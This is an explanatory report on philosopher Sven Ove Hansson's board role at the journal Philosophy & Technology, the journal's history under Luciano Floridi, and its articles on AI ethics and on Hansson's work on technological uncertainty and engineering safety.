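# Sven Ove Hansson and the journal Philosophy & Technology

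## Who edits Philosophy & Technology, and what is Hansson's role there?

Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Yale University, has been editor-in-chief of the Springer journal *Philosophy & Technology* since 2010, before its first issue came out. Sven Ove Hansson, a Swedish philosopher at the Royal Institute of Technology (KTH) in Stockholm, is on its editorial board, whose members advise the journal and review for it but don't decide what it publishes. Hansson is also editor-in-chief of the general philosophy journal *Theoria* and of two book series.

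The most detailed evidence is the journal's published list of editors and board members. Springer's April 2024 list, headed *Editors*, put Floridi alone at the top, followed by an executive board of eleven associate editors, each responsible for a field. David Watson of University College London was responsible for AI, data science and machine learning, and Thomas Powers of the University of Delaware for the philosophy of engineering. Hansson was one of 45 members of the ordinary editorial board, whom Springer listed alphabetically, without fields or duties.

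Floridi was still editor-in-chief well after that date. Springer's overview page for Philosophy & Technology gave him that title in June 2025, and he was still using it at the end of May 2026 in *Press*, a set of ready-made biographies on his own website. The evidence on Hansson is a little older and needs more care, because Springer does not keep its masthead strictly up to date. The April 2024 list gave Floridi's university as Oxford, although he had left for Yale in July 2023, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*. A name on such a list is good evidence that the journal appointed someone and has not removed him, but poor evidence of how much he does.

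Hansson's own descriptions of his work agree with Springer's. *CV for Sven Ove Hansson* (Hansson, 2016), from January 2016, lists him as the editor of *Theoria* and of one book series, and as a "member of the scientific editorial board" of *Philosophy & Technology*. *Sven Ove Hansson's homepage* lists him as editor-in-chief of *Theoria* and of two series, *Outstanding Contributions to Logic* and *Philosophy, Technology and Society*. It includes *Philosophy & Technology* among his board memberships, with journals such as *Synthese* and *Studia Logica*. The homepage is undated but was online in this form in December 2025. Hansson probably wrote it after January 2016, because it includes a series that is missing from the CV. He does not say when he joined the board of *Philosophy & Technology*.

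### What the two posts involve

An editor-in-chief is responsible for what a journal publishes and makes or delegates the final decisions. Under the review rules Springer posted for Philosophy & Technology in May 2024, original research within the journal's scope goes to double-blind peer review, in which authors and reviewers do not know each other's names. Under the same rules, authors may submit commentaries only by invitation, and the editor-in-chief reviews them himself, possibly with the executive editors.

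In June 2025 Springer reported a median of nine days from submission to first decision, and an average of three months for peer review. Very few outside reviews can have finished within nine days, so editors probably turn away a large share of papers on their own reading. Springer does not name the person who makes these early decisions, but they fall to the editor-in-chief or someone acting for him. These decisions, including whether a paper is "within scope", probably shape the journal at least as much as the reviewers' reports do.

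The same rules limit how editors can publish their own work in the journal. The editor-in-chief publishes no original research there, though Floridi does write editor letters, which are short signed pieces separate from the research articles. Executive editors and board members may submit research, but it goes through the usual double-blind review and they may not handle their own submissions. As a board member, Hansson could submit a paper under these conditions.

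Springer's rules don't describe the role of ordinary board members. A neighbouring journal, hosted by TU Delft, gives some idea of the usual arrangement. Its editors-in-chief are Olya Kudina and Peter-Paul Verbeek, and Verbeek also sits with Hansson on the board of *Philosophy & Technology*. Its advisory board offers strategic advice and promotes the journal, but board members "never act as handling editor for submissions". That rule doesn't apply to Springer's journal, where board members might occasionally do more. Still, nothing in the masthead, the review rules or Hansson's own account indicates that he has a say over what *Philosophy & Technology* accepts.

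### The two philosophers

Hansson studied medicine and worked in chemicals regulation before he became an academic philosopher. Born in Kävlinge in southern Sweden in 1951, he took a bachelor's degree in medicine at Lund in 1972 and spent three years as the official responsible for industrial medicine and toxicology at the Swedish Factory Workers' Union. He then worked at the headquarters of the Social Democrats and began to study philosophy in his spare time. From 1983 to 1985 he was secretary general of a government committee on hazardous chemicals, whose work led to new legislation and a new agency, the National Chemicals Inspectorate. He also sat on the National Board for Spent Nuclear Fuel for eleven years, until 1992, by which time he was an academic. He earned one doctorate at Uppsala in 1991 and another at Lund in 1999, and has been professor of philosophy at KTH since 2000.

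Hansson's Uppsala thesis, *Belief Base Dynamics*, is on belief revision, the branch of logic concerned with how a rational person should change their beliefs when they learn something that conflicts with them. A "belief base" is the limited set of beliefs a person holds in their own right, as opposed to everything that follows from them. He also works on decision theory, the study of how to choose when outcomes are uncertain. Outside logic, he is best known for the philosophy of risk, which covers what risk is, how anyone can know it, and when it is right to expose people to it. Aalto University's *Sven Ove Hansson*, a biography for a 2020 risk conference, credits him with well over 350 refereed papers and lists *The Ethics of Risk* (2013) and the co-edited *Handbook of Safety Principles* (2018) among his books.

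Floridi's background is in logic and the theory of knowledge. He was born in Rome in 1964, graduated from La Sapienza in 1988 and finished his doctorate at Warwick in 1990. He writes in *About* that he worked on philosophical logic with Susan Haack at Warwick and then with Michael Dummett at Oxford. His main project since then has been the philosophy of information, which he is setting out in a planned four-volume work. That project led him to digital ethics, which studies the moral questions that computing and data raise. When he took on the journal, he was a professor at the University of Hertfordshire, where he held a UNESCO chair in information and computer ethics, and was finishing four years as president of the International Association for Computing and Philosophy. He later held a chair at the Oxford Internet Institute and is now founding director of Yale's Digital Ethics Center.

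Floridi has also worked closely with governments and technology companies. He disclosed in an integrity statement on his Oxford Internet Institute profile that Facebook, Fujitsu, Google, Microsoft and Tencent had helped fund his research over the previous five years, as had public bodies such as the European Commission. This is relevant to readers because the journal he edits publishes on the ethics of AI, but the disclosure is not evidence that the funding affected any editorial decision.

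### How old the journal is, and whether Floridi founded it

The start of *Philosophy & Technology* can plausibly be dated to 1988 or 2011. In spring 1988, the Transaction Periodicals Consortium at Rutgers University launched a quarterly called *Knowledge in Society*. Its title changed to *Knowledge and Policy* after three volumes, and to *Knowledge, Technology & Policy* in 1998, with volume 11. The journal later passed to Springer and kept that last title until December 2010, according to Texas A&M University Libraries' catalogue record *Knowledge, technology, & policy*. The first issue of *Philosophy & Technology* came out three months later as volume 24, number 1, according to the same library's next record, *Philosophy & technology*. There is no volume 1 of *Philosophy & Technology* because Springer continued the old numbering.

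In most other respects Springer and Floridi presented the journal as a fresh start. In July 2010 Floridi placed a notice in The Reasoner (2010), a monthly gazette for philosophers and logicians, under a heading that called *Philosophy & Technology* "a new journal by Springer". He promised to publish the best research "in all areas where philosophy and technology meet", and offered up to two prizes a year for unpublished papers, each worth €500, half of it in Springer books. The notice does not mention *Knowledge, Technology & Policy*, and neither does *New Journal*, an announcement of the "first, launching issue" of March 2011. That issue opened with a three-page editor letter by Floridi on the mediating role of philosophy, and its authors included Albert Borgmann, Diane Michelfelder and Evan Selinger, all of whom were on the editorial board in 2024. The journal's aims have barely changed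 since. In 2025 Springer still invited work "regardless of the tradition, school of thought or disciplinary background", in the same words as Floridi's notice.

Floridi already had a large presence in the old journal, so the break was less sharp than the announcements imply. In *Luciano Floridi's philosophy of technology*, Demir (2010) filled a 281-page double issue of the journal's last volume with papers on Floridi's work, shortly before Floridi became editor of its successor. In one of them, Jean-Gabriel Ganascia reconsidered the epistemology of AI in light of Floridi's philosophy of information.

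Floridi was the first editor-in-chief under the journal's present title. He announced it to other philosophers and wrote the piece that opened the first issue, so "founding editor" is a fair description if it means no more than that. He did not found the run of volumes, which was 22 years old when he arrived. His own wording is more modest. He writes that in 2010 he "was appointed Editor-in-Chief of Springer's new journal", though on the same page he calls himself the founding director of the Yale centre. The University of Oxford's *Professor Luciano Floridi* also says he "was appointed". There is no record of whether he or Springer had the idea of turning a policy quarterly into a philosophy journal.

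### Four similar names

Hansson has a connection with four bodies or publications whose names combine philosophy and technology, and his position differs in each.

| Name | What it is | Who runs it | Hansson's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Philosophy & Technology* | Springer journal | Luciano Floridi, editor-in-chief | Editorial board member |
| *Philosophy, Technology and Society* | Book series | Sven Ove Hansson, editor-in-chief | Editor-in-chief |
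| Society for Philosophy and Technology | Scholarly association | A president, newly elected every two years | President, 2011–2013 |
| *Techné* | The society's journal | Kirk Besmer and Stacey Irwin, editors-in-chief | Editorial board member |

The book series is the only one of the four that Hansson edits, and it has no visible link with the Springer journal. The bookseller Hive's entry for *The Ethics of Technology*, an anthology Hansson edited, lists the book as part of the series. Rowman and Littlefield International published it, according to KTH's *Sven Ove Hansson has edited the book The Ethics of Technology* (2017). Springer has a series with a similar name, *Philosophy of Engineering and Technology*, and Hansson was on its advisory board in 2016.

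The Society for Philosophy and Technology dates from 1976, according to its *About SPT*, and is older than any of the publications. It holds an international conference every two years. Hansson joined its board in 2007 and became president in 2011. The society's *SPT History* lists him between Philip Brey and Peter-Paul Verbeek. The Springer journal's first issue also appeared in 2011, but the society does not publish that journal.

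The society's own journal is *Techné*, which appears three times a year. It began in 1995 as an electronic quarterly that replaced the society's book series, according to the Society for Philosophy and Technology's *About the Society*, and has had its present name since 2000. The Society for Philosophy and Technology's *Techné* gives its subject as the philosophical analysis of technological systems, which overlaps heavily with the scope Floridi set for Springer's journal. Nine of the twenty presidents the society elected between 1981 and 2021, including Hansson, were on the editorial board of *Philosophy & Technology* in April 2024, so a seat there was common for a senior figure in the field. Per Sandin, whose doctorate Hansson supervised at KTH, was on the same board.

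## What has the journal published on the ethics and governance of AI?

Much of what *Philosophy & Technology* publishes on AI is moral and conceptual philosophy, on questions such as what counts as explaining a machine's decision or whether a chatbot can apologise on someone's behalf. Floridi has commented more directly on AI law in his editor letters.

### How a piece gets in

The dates printed on individual pieces show how differently the journal handles double-blind reviewed articles, invited commentaries and Floridi's editor letters. Battisti's *Second-Person Authenticity and the Mediating Role of AI* (2025), a research article, was accepted 102 days after submission, close to Springer's average. Lang's *Assessing the Risk of Domination and Depoliticized Aspiration with Personalized AI Advisors* (2025), a commentary, was accepted after eight days. Floridi's *The European Legislation on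 AI* (2021), an editor letter, was accepted the day it was received. Floridi thanked seven people for comments on an earlier version, but that is not anonymous review, so anyone citing an editor letter should treat it as signed opinion.

Scholars write to the assistant editor to propose a reply, a book symposium, a special issue or a focused debate. They send proposals for a topical collection, a set of articles on one theme under guest editors, to Springer's publishing staff.

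Readership of Philosophy & Technology has grown quickly. Springer's page for the journal reported 909,960 downloads in 2023 and a median of 14 days from submission to first decision. Downloads rose to 1.1 million in 2024, and in June 2025 Springer gave the median as nine days. An unofficial copy of the page from April 2026, which is weaker evidence than the original, lists 1.5 million downloads in 2025 and a median of 11 days. Springer does not break down downloads by subject, so these figures don't show how much of the growth comes from AI.

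### Floridi's letters on AI law

Floridi has written short pieces for the journal throughout his time as editor. A list by sdvig press, *Luciano Floridi*, shows that he published in all four issues of 2017, and his subjects up to 2019 include robot taxes, deepfakes and the governance of digital technology.

Floridi wrote the 2021 letter a month after the European Commission proposed the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. He had sat on the expert group whose ethical guidelines the proposal adopted, so he was not a neutral observer. He approved of the proposal's basic philosophy. The law would apply to any AI system that affected people in the EU, wherever the company behind it was based. He expected many firms to follow EU standards elsewhere too, because a single approach is more practical. He also praised the Commission for refusing to treat AI systems as legal persons,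 which would keep responsibility with the people who design, make, sell and use them.

He criticised the proposal for using "high-risk" for two different things: software that steers a driverless car, which may kill people if it fails, and live facial recognition by the police, which people may abuse when it works. In his view, regulators should want the first to be resilient and should resist the second, and if they confuse the two, they will struggle to say what an audit should check. He also thought that the proposal offered too little redress to people harmed by AI. He considered its demand for training data "free of errors and complete" unrealistic and suggested minimum thresholds instead. Finally, he worried that companies would do ethically dubious development abroad and then sell the results in the EU.

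The EU adopted the Act on 13 March 2024, according to the European Review of Books' *The EU’s artificial intelligence act, reviewed*, nearly three years after the proposal. The final text moved in the direction Floridi wanted on data. Article 10 requires data to be complete and free of errors only "to the best extent possible". Many others had also objected to the original wording, so the change is not evidence that his letter had any influence.

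A second letter, Floridi's *On the Brussels-Washington Consensus About the Legal Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), turned out to be too hopeful. It compared the Commission's definition of AI with the one in President Biden's executive order of October 2023. Both describe a system that works towards "human-defined objectives". Floridi put great weight on this phrase because he took it to mean that the law will look for the people behind an AI system when it causes harm. He criticised the American definition for leaving out "content" as a kind of output, which on a strict reading excluded much of generative AI. He also objected that the European definition covered only software, and he feared that makers of fridges and washing machines would make their products less clever to stay outside the law.

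The consensus did not last. The OECD, a group of mostly rich countries whose definitions many governments use, had already dropped "human-defined" from its own text, which Floridi called a mistake. The final AI Act follows the OECD and refers to "explicit or implicit objectives". President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the American definition remains in the 2020 statute from which the order took it. Floridi's underlying concern was responsibility, and the final Act still places its duties on the companies and public bodies that supply and use AI, even though it does not say that people define all of a system's objectives.

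The same letter dismisses a whole area of debate in one line: "Existential risks can be left to Hollywood movies." Many people in the field disagreed, and in May 2023 hundreds of AI researchers and executives had signed a statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. A reviewer would probably have asked for an argument to support the letter's claim.

### Zednik on explaining opaque systems

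*Solving the Black Box Problem* (Zednik, 2019) sets out what it takes to explain an AI system whose workings nobody fully understands. It starts from the fact that developers who use machine learning choose a system's design and training data, while training sets the values of its many internal parameters. The journal published this research article online in 2019 and then in volume 34, dated 2021.

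Zednik argues that a system is opaque only to particular people, not in itself. He takes this from the philosopher Paul Humphreys, who calls a system opaque to someone who does not know all the elements relevant to explaining it. Different people need to know different elements, which Zednik illustrates with a bank that uses machine learning to score loan applicants. A teller needs to know *what* the system does: what to type in, in which format, and which number to pass on. The employee deciding on the loan needs to know *why* a score of 0.794 indicates a high risk. Applicants and regulators also have *why* questions, such as whether the system has learned to treat a foreign birthplace as a sign of risk. Engineers who want to change the system need to know *how* it gets from input to output. Zednik takes these questions from David Marr, a neuroscientist who argued that a full explanation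 of vision has to work at several levels.

Many people therefore need to know only which features of the world the system responds to, not how it works inside. Zednik retells a story, probably apocryphal, about a neural network that seemed to distinguish friendly tanks from enemy ones. The friendly tanks in its training photographs stood in sunshine and the enemy tanks under cloud, and the network had learned to recognise the weather. A heatmap, which marks the parts of an image that contributed most to the answer, would probably have highlighted the clouds. Heatmaps help only if the marked pixels look like something a person can recognise, and machine learning often picks up patterns that people can't recognise.

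*Reasons, Values, Stakeholders* (2021) objects that matching explanations to what each person needs to know isn't enough, because social and ethical values matter too. An applicant could fully understand that her postcode lowered her score and still want to know why the bank thinks using postcodes is fair. This is a gap in Zednik's framework if it is meant to cover everything people may demand of an AI decision. He was asking the narrower question of when an explanation succeeds, and an explanation can succeed even if the decision is unfair. The techniques he assessed are now old, but his question about who needs which explanation also applies to newer systems.

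### Battisti on apologies by chatbot

Davide Battisti's article is about what people owe each other when AI writes their messages. In his main example, Jamie pastes an argument with their partner Kia into ChatGPT and sends back the replies it generates. The replies express what Jamie means better than Jamie could, and they persuade Kia. Battisti cites a January 2024 survey in which 33% of American men aged 18 to 34, and 14% of women, had used ChatGPT for relationship advice.

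Many people feel that Jamie has done something wrong, but it is hard to say what. Battisti argues that secrecy doesn't explain it, because Kia might still be unhappy if Jamie had been open about using ChatGPT. Laziness doesn't explain it either, since some people apologise well with hardly any effort and nobody blames them. Battisti also rejects a lack of commitment as the explanation, since someone who is bad at arguments may turn to ChatGPT precisely because the relationship matters to them.

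Battisti's own explanation is a lack of "second-person authenticity", which the other person in the relationship assesses. To meet this standard, Jamie must go through the thinking and feeling that the act requires, and the act must fit the character Jamie has shown in the relationship. Battisti applies the standard to only some of what couples do. A man who mows the lawn badly can pay a gardener and his partner will be pleased, but if her sister dies, he can't pay a psychologist, however skilled, to console her in his place. Battisti puts apologies in the same class as consolation.

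Lavazza (2025), in *AI, Authenticity, and the Chatbot between Us*, shares the worry but thinks that AI can sometimes help. Someone who works on the message reflectively, as a co-author, may engage more seriously with the quarrel than they would alone. Lavazza appeals to the theory of the extended mind, according to which tools can form part of a person's thinking. In his reply, Battisti concedes at most that co-authorship might fit a case in which the partner postpones the judgement about authenticity.

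Barbro Fröding, from Hansson's department at KTH, and Martin Peterson also wrote a comment, listed in KTH's *Recent publications from the Division of Philosophy*. They ask in the title whether an eloquent love letter by AI is better than a clunky one by your partner. Battisti's theory implies that the clunky letter has a value the eloquent one lacks, but it doesn't settle which letter is better overall, since good writing has some value too.

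The theory also has a weakness, which Battisti partly acknowledges. He bases these duties on what partners can reasonably expect of each other, and he accepts that expectations vary between couples. Most people already accept a printed verse in a birthday card. If couples come to accept help from AI in the same way, his theory implies that much of the duty disappears. He has a good argument that Jamie wronged Kia if Kia expected Jamie's own words, but not that apologies written with AI are wrong in general.

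### Queloz and Lang on personalised AI advisers

A debate from late 2025 moves from private life to political power. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon*, defends AI advisers that learn a user's own values instead of applying a fixed moral theory such as utilitarianism. The adviser would keep one model of the user as they are and another of the person they want to become, and would suggest ways to narrow the gap. But people change their minds about who they want to become. Suppose someone who has resolved to give up meat asks whether to eat a dish that a generous host has cooked. The adviser has to judge whether the user is reconsidering the resolution or is merely tempted to break it. Lang proposes "co-reasoning", in which the adviser points out conflicts between what the user says and does, and argues with them about it, but the user decides.

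Matthieu Queloz replied in an invited commentary, *Dropping Anchor in Rough Seas*, that this leaves out power. He follows the political theorist Judith Shklar, who held that liberal societies should put preventing the worst evils ahead of achieving the greatest good. The evil he wants to prevent here is the manipulation of users by whoever controls the adviser. Queloz thinks the user would be at a disadvantage even without such interference, because the adviser could answer any change of heart by citing 132 earlier occasions on which the user felt differently. He also fears that personal advice will turn political problems into private ones. An underpaid worker, for instance, might get help with budgeting and never hear about unions. He therefore wants designers to put freedom from domination before users' personal goals, and he wants the public to be able to contest the norms the advisers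 follow. He also thinks some civic burdens should not be personalised.

Lang accepted the first two of these demands, with reservations about how far democratic control should go. He rejected the last, arguing that an adviser that pressed civic duties on unwilling users would no longer be personalised. On manipulation, he answered that an adviser built to his design would take in information only from its user, so outsiders could steer it only through the basic assumptions its designers build in. As for the 132 occasions, he argued that strong evidence ought to be hard to resist, and that thirty friends and relatives who all remembered the same thing would also be hard to resist.

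Queloz makes the stronger argument about manipulation. Lang says that his design rules out interference "if honored" and treats how to make companies comply as a separate question, but Queloz is worried about compliance. The comparison with thirty friends doesn't help much, because no single company owns the friends. Lang is more convincing on politics. An adviser that follows its user's values could serve a committed activist as well as someone who wants to withdraw from public life.

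### Who is responsible for a text written with AI?

In *Authorship After Generative AI*, Uebel and Hamamra (2026) argue that the solitary author was always something of a myth, because writers have always depended on archives, infrastructure and other people's labour. They say generative AI has made this dependence harder to ignore. Drawing on Barthes, Foucault and recent legal debates, they propose a "relational" view of responsibility.

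Tiegue Vieira Rodrigues takes a more individual approach in the same volume. According to Mollema's summary in *The Apt Curation Model and the Need for More Conceptual Ethics*, Rodrigues sees the author of an AI-assisted text as a skilled curator, with particular virtues in conversing with the system, evaluating its output, and combining and structuring the results. Uebel and Hamamra describe more realistically how texts come about, but Rodrigues's approach is easier to turn into a rule because it identifies one person who has to answer for the text, and whom an editor can contact about problems such as an invented quotation.

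### What an editor can shape

Floridi's letters are his most visible way to influence what the journal publishes about AI, but invitations may matter more. The exchange between Lang and Queloz followed an earlier one, which began with Queloz's research article on whether AI can rely on truths fitting together into a system. He doubts that it can in the case of values. Leuenberger (2025) commented on the article in *Against Personalized AI Moral Advisors*, and Queloz replied in *On the Fundamental Limitations of AI Moral Advisors*. The two exchanges produced six pieces by three philosophers within about a year, of which two were research articles and four were commentaries. Commentaries need an invitation, so the journal's coverage of AI advisers partly reflects its editors' choices.

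Topical collections can have a similar effect, because a call for papers on a theme encourages people to write about it. But an editor can't decide what authors will argue, how reviewers will judge their papers, or whether anyone will write good papers on a neglected subject. Floridi has the most control over the short pieces and over which papers go to reviewers.

### Other places to publish

Authors whom Floridi turns down can submit to other journals, but members of his own board have edited two of them. Jeroen van den Hoven of Delft founded *Ethics and Information Technology* and has long edited it. Mariarosaria Taddeo of Oxford was editor-in-chief of *Minds and Machines* for several years. Both were on the board of *Philosophy & Technology* in April 2024, according to *Editors*. Springer publishes all three journals, which also share authors. Queloz, for example, published a related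 paper on explainable AI in *Minds and Machines* in 2025.

The journal *Philosophy of AI* and *Oxford Studies in Philosophy of AI and Computing* are newer venues that specialise in the field. *Oxford Studies* was announced in October 2026, so it is too early to judge what kind of work it will mostly publish.

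## What has Hansson written in the journal?

Hansson's articles for *Philosophy & Technology* are mostly about how to make sensible decisions about technology whose effects nobody can predict. Three appeared in 2011, the journal's first year under its present title. Doorn (2019), in *Sven Ove Hansson’s contribution to Philosophy of Technology and Engineering*, counted four papers by December 2019, including one still forthcoming. Hansson and two colleagues published an overview of the ethics of self-driving vehicles in 2021, so the total is probably at least five. The overview is the closest of these articles to AI.

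### Why prediction fails

In *Coping with the Unpredictable Effects of Future Technologies* (2011), Hansson criticises two disciplines that developed in the 1960s. Technology assessment was meant to predict the social consequences of new technologies. From 1972 to 1995, the US Congress had an office for it that produced more than 700 reports. Risk analysis estimates how likely particular harms are and how bad they would be. Hansson thinks that both have failed to predict the effects of technological choices and that people should stop expecting them to.

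He had explained why a year earlier. Nobody can list all the side effects of a device that doesn't exist yet. Users also react in unexpected ways, such as driving less carefully in safer cars. Societies find new uses for inventions. In 1879 an official of the British Post Office told the House of Commons that the telephone would see little use in Britain because the country had plenty of boys to carry messages. He thought of it as a better telegraph, because people had not yet invented the social practice of telephone conversation. Finally, technologies interact with ecosystems, as the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer did.

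Risk analysis works best when the dangers are familiar. Hansson compares it to roulette, where a gambler can calculate the odds. He compares new technology to an unexplored jungle, where a traveller knows neither the odds nor all the dangers. In an earlier paper on nanotechnology, *Great Uncertainty About Small Things*, Hansson (2005) calls the traveller's situation "great uncertainty". People in it may not know their options, the possible consequences or which experts to trust.

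### Arguments from what might happen

In this situation, opponents of a technology tend to argue that it could lead to a disaster, and enthusiasts that it could cure a disease. Hansson calls these "mere possibility arguments" because they draw a conclusion about what to do solely from the fact that an action might have some effect.

Such arguments can be good. If a visitor to an arms factory picks up a new pistol and puts it to his head as a joke, "it may be loaded" is reason enough to stop him, even if nobody has any evidence that it is. But people can invent as many of these arguments as they like. Almost any action, for example, could start a social conflict that ends in war. Anyone who responds only to the possibilities that others have mentioned is therefore likely to get a biased selection, especially if one side of a debate has more money or passion.

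Hansson's 2011 method for testing these arguments has five steps. Brain implants make a good example because he discussed them in both earlier and later work. The example below follows the 2011 steps but takes most of its evidence from other papers. It starts with someone who opposes research on implants because they could let others control a person's behaviour.

The first step is to look for possibilities that support other conclusions. Implants might also restore movement and sensation to disabled people, relieve psychiatric illness, or accidentally change a patient's personality.

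Scientists then examine the possibilities and may refute some and make others more specific. In *Neuroethics for Fantasyland or for the Clinic?* (2020), Hansson wrote that no one seemed to have proposed a credible way to build a harmless interface with more than a tiny fraction of the brain's activity. That weakens the fear of complete mind control. Personality change, however, is a known side effect of brain surgery, such as tumour removal. It seems to be rare with deep brain stimulation in its current uses, but doctors have reason to watch for it when they stimulate new areas of the brain.

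The third step consists of two symmetry tests. The first is whether the same action could just as plausibly have an opposite effect that matters at least as much. Here it could, since many patients treated for obsessive-compulsive disorder said they had become "more themselves". The second is whether something just as bad could happen without the action. Severe mental illness can change people too, so the mere possibility of personality change is a weak argument against implants. Evidence that a particular implant often causes changes that patients regret would be a much better argument.

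The fourth step is to judge how serious the remaining possibilities are. Hansson's criteria are whether the technology is new, whether its effects could spread without limit in space and time, and whether it interferes with a complex system. A new type of brain implant meets the first criterion, and it meets the third because the brain is a complex system. But the direct harm is mostly limited to the patient, unlike the harm from a self-spreading organism.

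In the last step, which Hansson calls hypothetical retrospection, decision-makers imagine looking back from several possible futures and ask whether they could still defend their choice, given what they knew when they made it. Doctors whose patient's character changed for the worse could probably defend the operation if she had known the risk, had no better treatment and received careful follow-up. A hospital that refused all implants would have to justify itself to patients who stayed ill. In this example the method favours careful trials over a ban or unrestricted use.

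### Can an imagined benefit cancel an imagined harm?

The danger of the first symmetry test is that enthusiasts could answer every imagined harm with an imagined benefit. Hansson allows such an answer only if the benefit is at least as plausible as the harm and achieving it is at least as urgent as preventing the harm. If the two are equally urgent, the benefit cancels the objection but gives no reason to go ahead.

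His example is an argument against insect-sized flying robots, which armies might use for attacks. Someone could reply that the robots might also gather intelligence, and that countries with reliable intelligence about each other are less likely to go to war. The critic could then point to terrorists, and the defender could answer that the robots would make it harder for terrorists to hide. Hansson leaves the dispute open. He thinks the test is useful because it makes both sides reveal their assumptions.

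The first condition is weaker than it looks, because Hansson also treats two possibilities as equal when nobody can tell which is more plausible. He does this to avoid bringing probabilities in "through the backdoor". When people know very little, they can't rank almost any pair of possibilities by plausibility, so the comparison depends mostly on urgency, and optimists and pessimists are likely to disagree about that as well. The method can expose careless arguments, but it can't settle a dispute between people who weigh disasters and benefits differently.

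Hansson uses the second symmetry test against the fear of a "nano divide" between people with access to nanotechnology and people without it. Any useful new technology could create such a gap, so he doesn't count it as an argument against nanotechnology in particular. Likewise, he treats cheap desalination as a reason to support research in general, because nobody knows which technology will achieve it. This reasoning is sound for choosing which technology to fund. But governments often regulate one technology at a time, and if they set inequality aside each time because it is a general problem, they may never deal with it.

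Some ethicists reject Hansson's whole approach to remote possibilities. Hansson quotes Patrick Lin and Fritz Allhoff, who argued that people would have to seriously consider any possibility of a policy leading to a devastating war, "no matter how remote". He also quotes Rebecca Roache, who thought that preparing for very unlikely disasters can be worthwhile. Her example was the fear that the Large Hadron Collider, the particle accelerator near Geneva, would destroy the Earth. That fear led to a lawsuit to stop the collider.

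Hansson replies that nobody can act on every remote possibility, and that science can rule out many of them. Particles from space have always hit the Earth with energies at least as high as the collider's, and they haven't destroyed it. In 1969 some people feared that "polywater", a supposed new form of water, would convert all the natural water on the planet, but chemists soon showed that it didn't exist. These are good answers, but the collider was an unusually easy case because similar collisions had already happened naturally. Many new technologies have no such precedent, and scientists may be unable to say much about them until somebody has built them.

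The early history of genetic engineering gives some support to both sides. In July 1974 researchers voluntarily paused some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different sources. They lifted the pause in February 1975, after agreeing on safeguards. Hansson thinks they were right to resume and complains that the original fears still have a "ghost life" in ethics. But they had paused in response to possibilities that nobody could yet assess. The pause delayed the experiments by about seven months and gave scientists time to do what he recommends in his second step.

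Hansson has kept developing these ideas outside the journal. In *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* (2016), he and Hirsch Hadorn presented argument analysis as a way to discuss proposals such as spraying reflective particles into the stratosphere to cool the climate, where even a thorough study may miss some of the risks. He has also become more favorable toward technology assessment. In *Ethics and technology assessment* (2024), he advises ethicists to learn from the field's focus on "reasonably plausible future developments". This is compatible with the 2011 article, because assessors can study plausible developments without claiming to know which will happen.

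### Safety factors and probabilistic design

The next article in the same issue, *Should Probabilistic Design Replace Safety Factors?*, is about uncertainty in ordinary engineering. Hansson wrote it with Neelke Doorn, a civil engineer and philosopher from Delft who joined his group in Stockholm for a semester in 2010. They compare two ways of deciding how strong to make a structure.

A safety factor is the ratio of the load a structure is built to bear to the load it is expected to carry. If engineers expect a beam to carry 100 kilonewtons and use a safety factor of 2, they design it to bear 200, and they don't need to know the probability of failure to do so.

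In probabilistic design, engineers estimate how much the load and the strength vary and calculate how often the load will exceed the strength. Suppose the load on the beam averages 100 kilonewtons with a standard deviation of 15, and its strength averages 200 with a standard deviation of 20. If both are normally distributed and independent, the margin averages 100 with a standard deviation of 25. The beam fails only if the margin falls four standard deviations below its average, which has a probability of about 1 in 32,000. Engineers who accept a probability of 1 in 10,000 could reduce the average strength to about 193 and save some material.

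Suppose the steel is less uniform than they thought, and the standard deviation of its strength is 30. The probability of failure rises to about 1 in 700, although the safety factor is still 2. A safety factor can therefore hide a large difference in risk. But the accuracy of the calculated probability depends on the estimates used. It also depends on the assumed shape of the distribution, especially at the extremes, where failures happen and engineers have the fewest measurements.

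The probability of an accident is even harder to calculate when several things must go wrong to cause it. If each of two safety valves has a 1 in 500 chance of failing in a given year, the chance that both will fail is 1 in 250,000 only if the failures are independent. But a fire could disable both valves, or a maintenance team could make the same mistake on both. If a tenth of one valve's failures have a cause that also disables the other, the chance of a double failure is at least 1 in 5,000.

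Doorn and Hansson conclude that engineers need both methods. Probabilities are useful for setting priorities and comparing safety measures, but engineers can rarely treat them as objective figures for how often a structure will fail. Safety factors give some protection against dangers to which nobody can assign a meaningful probability, such as a type of failure that engineers don't yet know about. This conclusion is sensible, but it doesn't settle how large the safety factor should be. A larger factor nearly always gives more protection and costs more, so engineers have to decide how much protection against the unknown is worth paying for.

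### Radiation protection

*Radiation Protection: Sorting Out the Arguments*, from the next issue of 2011, is a six-page reply to the physicist Wade Allison, who had argued in the journal that people should accept much higher doses of radiation. Allison compared the permitted doses with natural background radiation and with the far larger doses that cancer patients receive. Hansson rejects his arguments, saying that these comparisons prove little by themselves because natural radiation can also be harmful, and cancer patients accept a dangerous dose to treat a more dangerous disease.

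### Self-driving vehicles

*Self-Driving Vehicles* (Hansson, Belin and Lundgren, 2021) surveys the ethical problems that driverless traffic is likely to cause. Matts-Åke Belin specializes in Vision Zero, Sweden's policy of eliminating deaths and serious injuries on the roads, and Björn Lundgren is a philosopher.

They expect much of the responsibility to shift from drivers to the companies that make the vehicles and the people who run the road system. Passengers who have no controls can hardly be blamed for how a car drives. Vision Zero already gives the designers of the road system ultimate responsibility for its safety. Passengers would still have some duties, such as wearing seatbelts, and the authors point out that children travelling alone might not do so.

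They also warn that the public may demand too much safety. If people are much less willing to accept deaths from driverless cars than deaths from human drivers, they may delay a technology that would save lives. If human drivers kill 1,000 people a year in some country and driverless cars would kill 700, each year of delay means 300 more deaths. But totals like these can hide who bears the risk. The average for human drivers includes drunk and reckless ones, so a car that is safer than average could still be more dangerous than a careful driver. It might also save passengers while killing more pedestrians.

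Several of the other problems have little to do with crashes. Companies could use data on people's journeys to send them commercial or political messages. If passengers can pay for a faster journey, rich and poor may end up travelling separately. Criminals could also hack into a car and make it crash.

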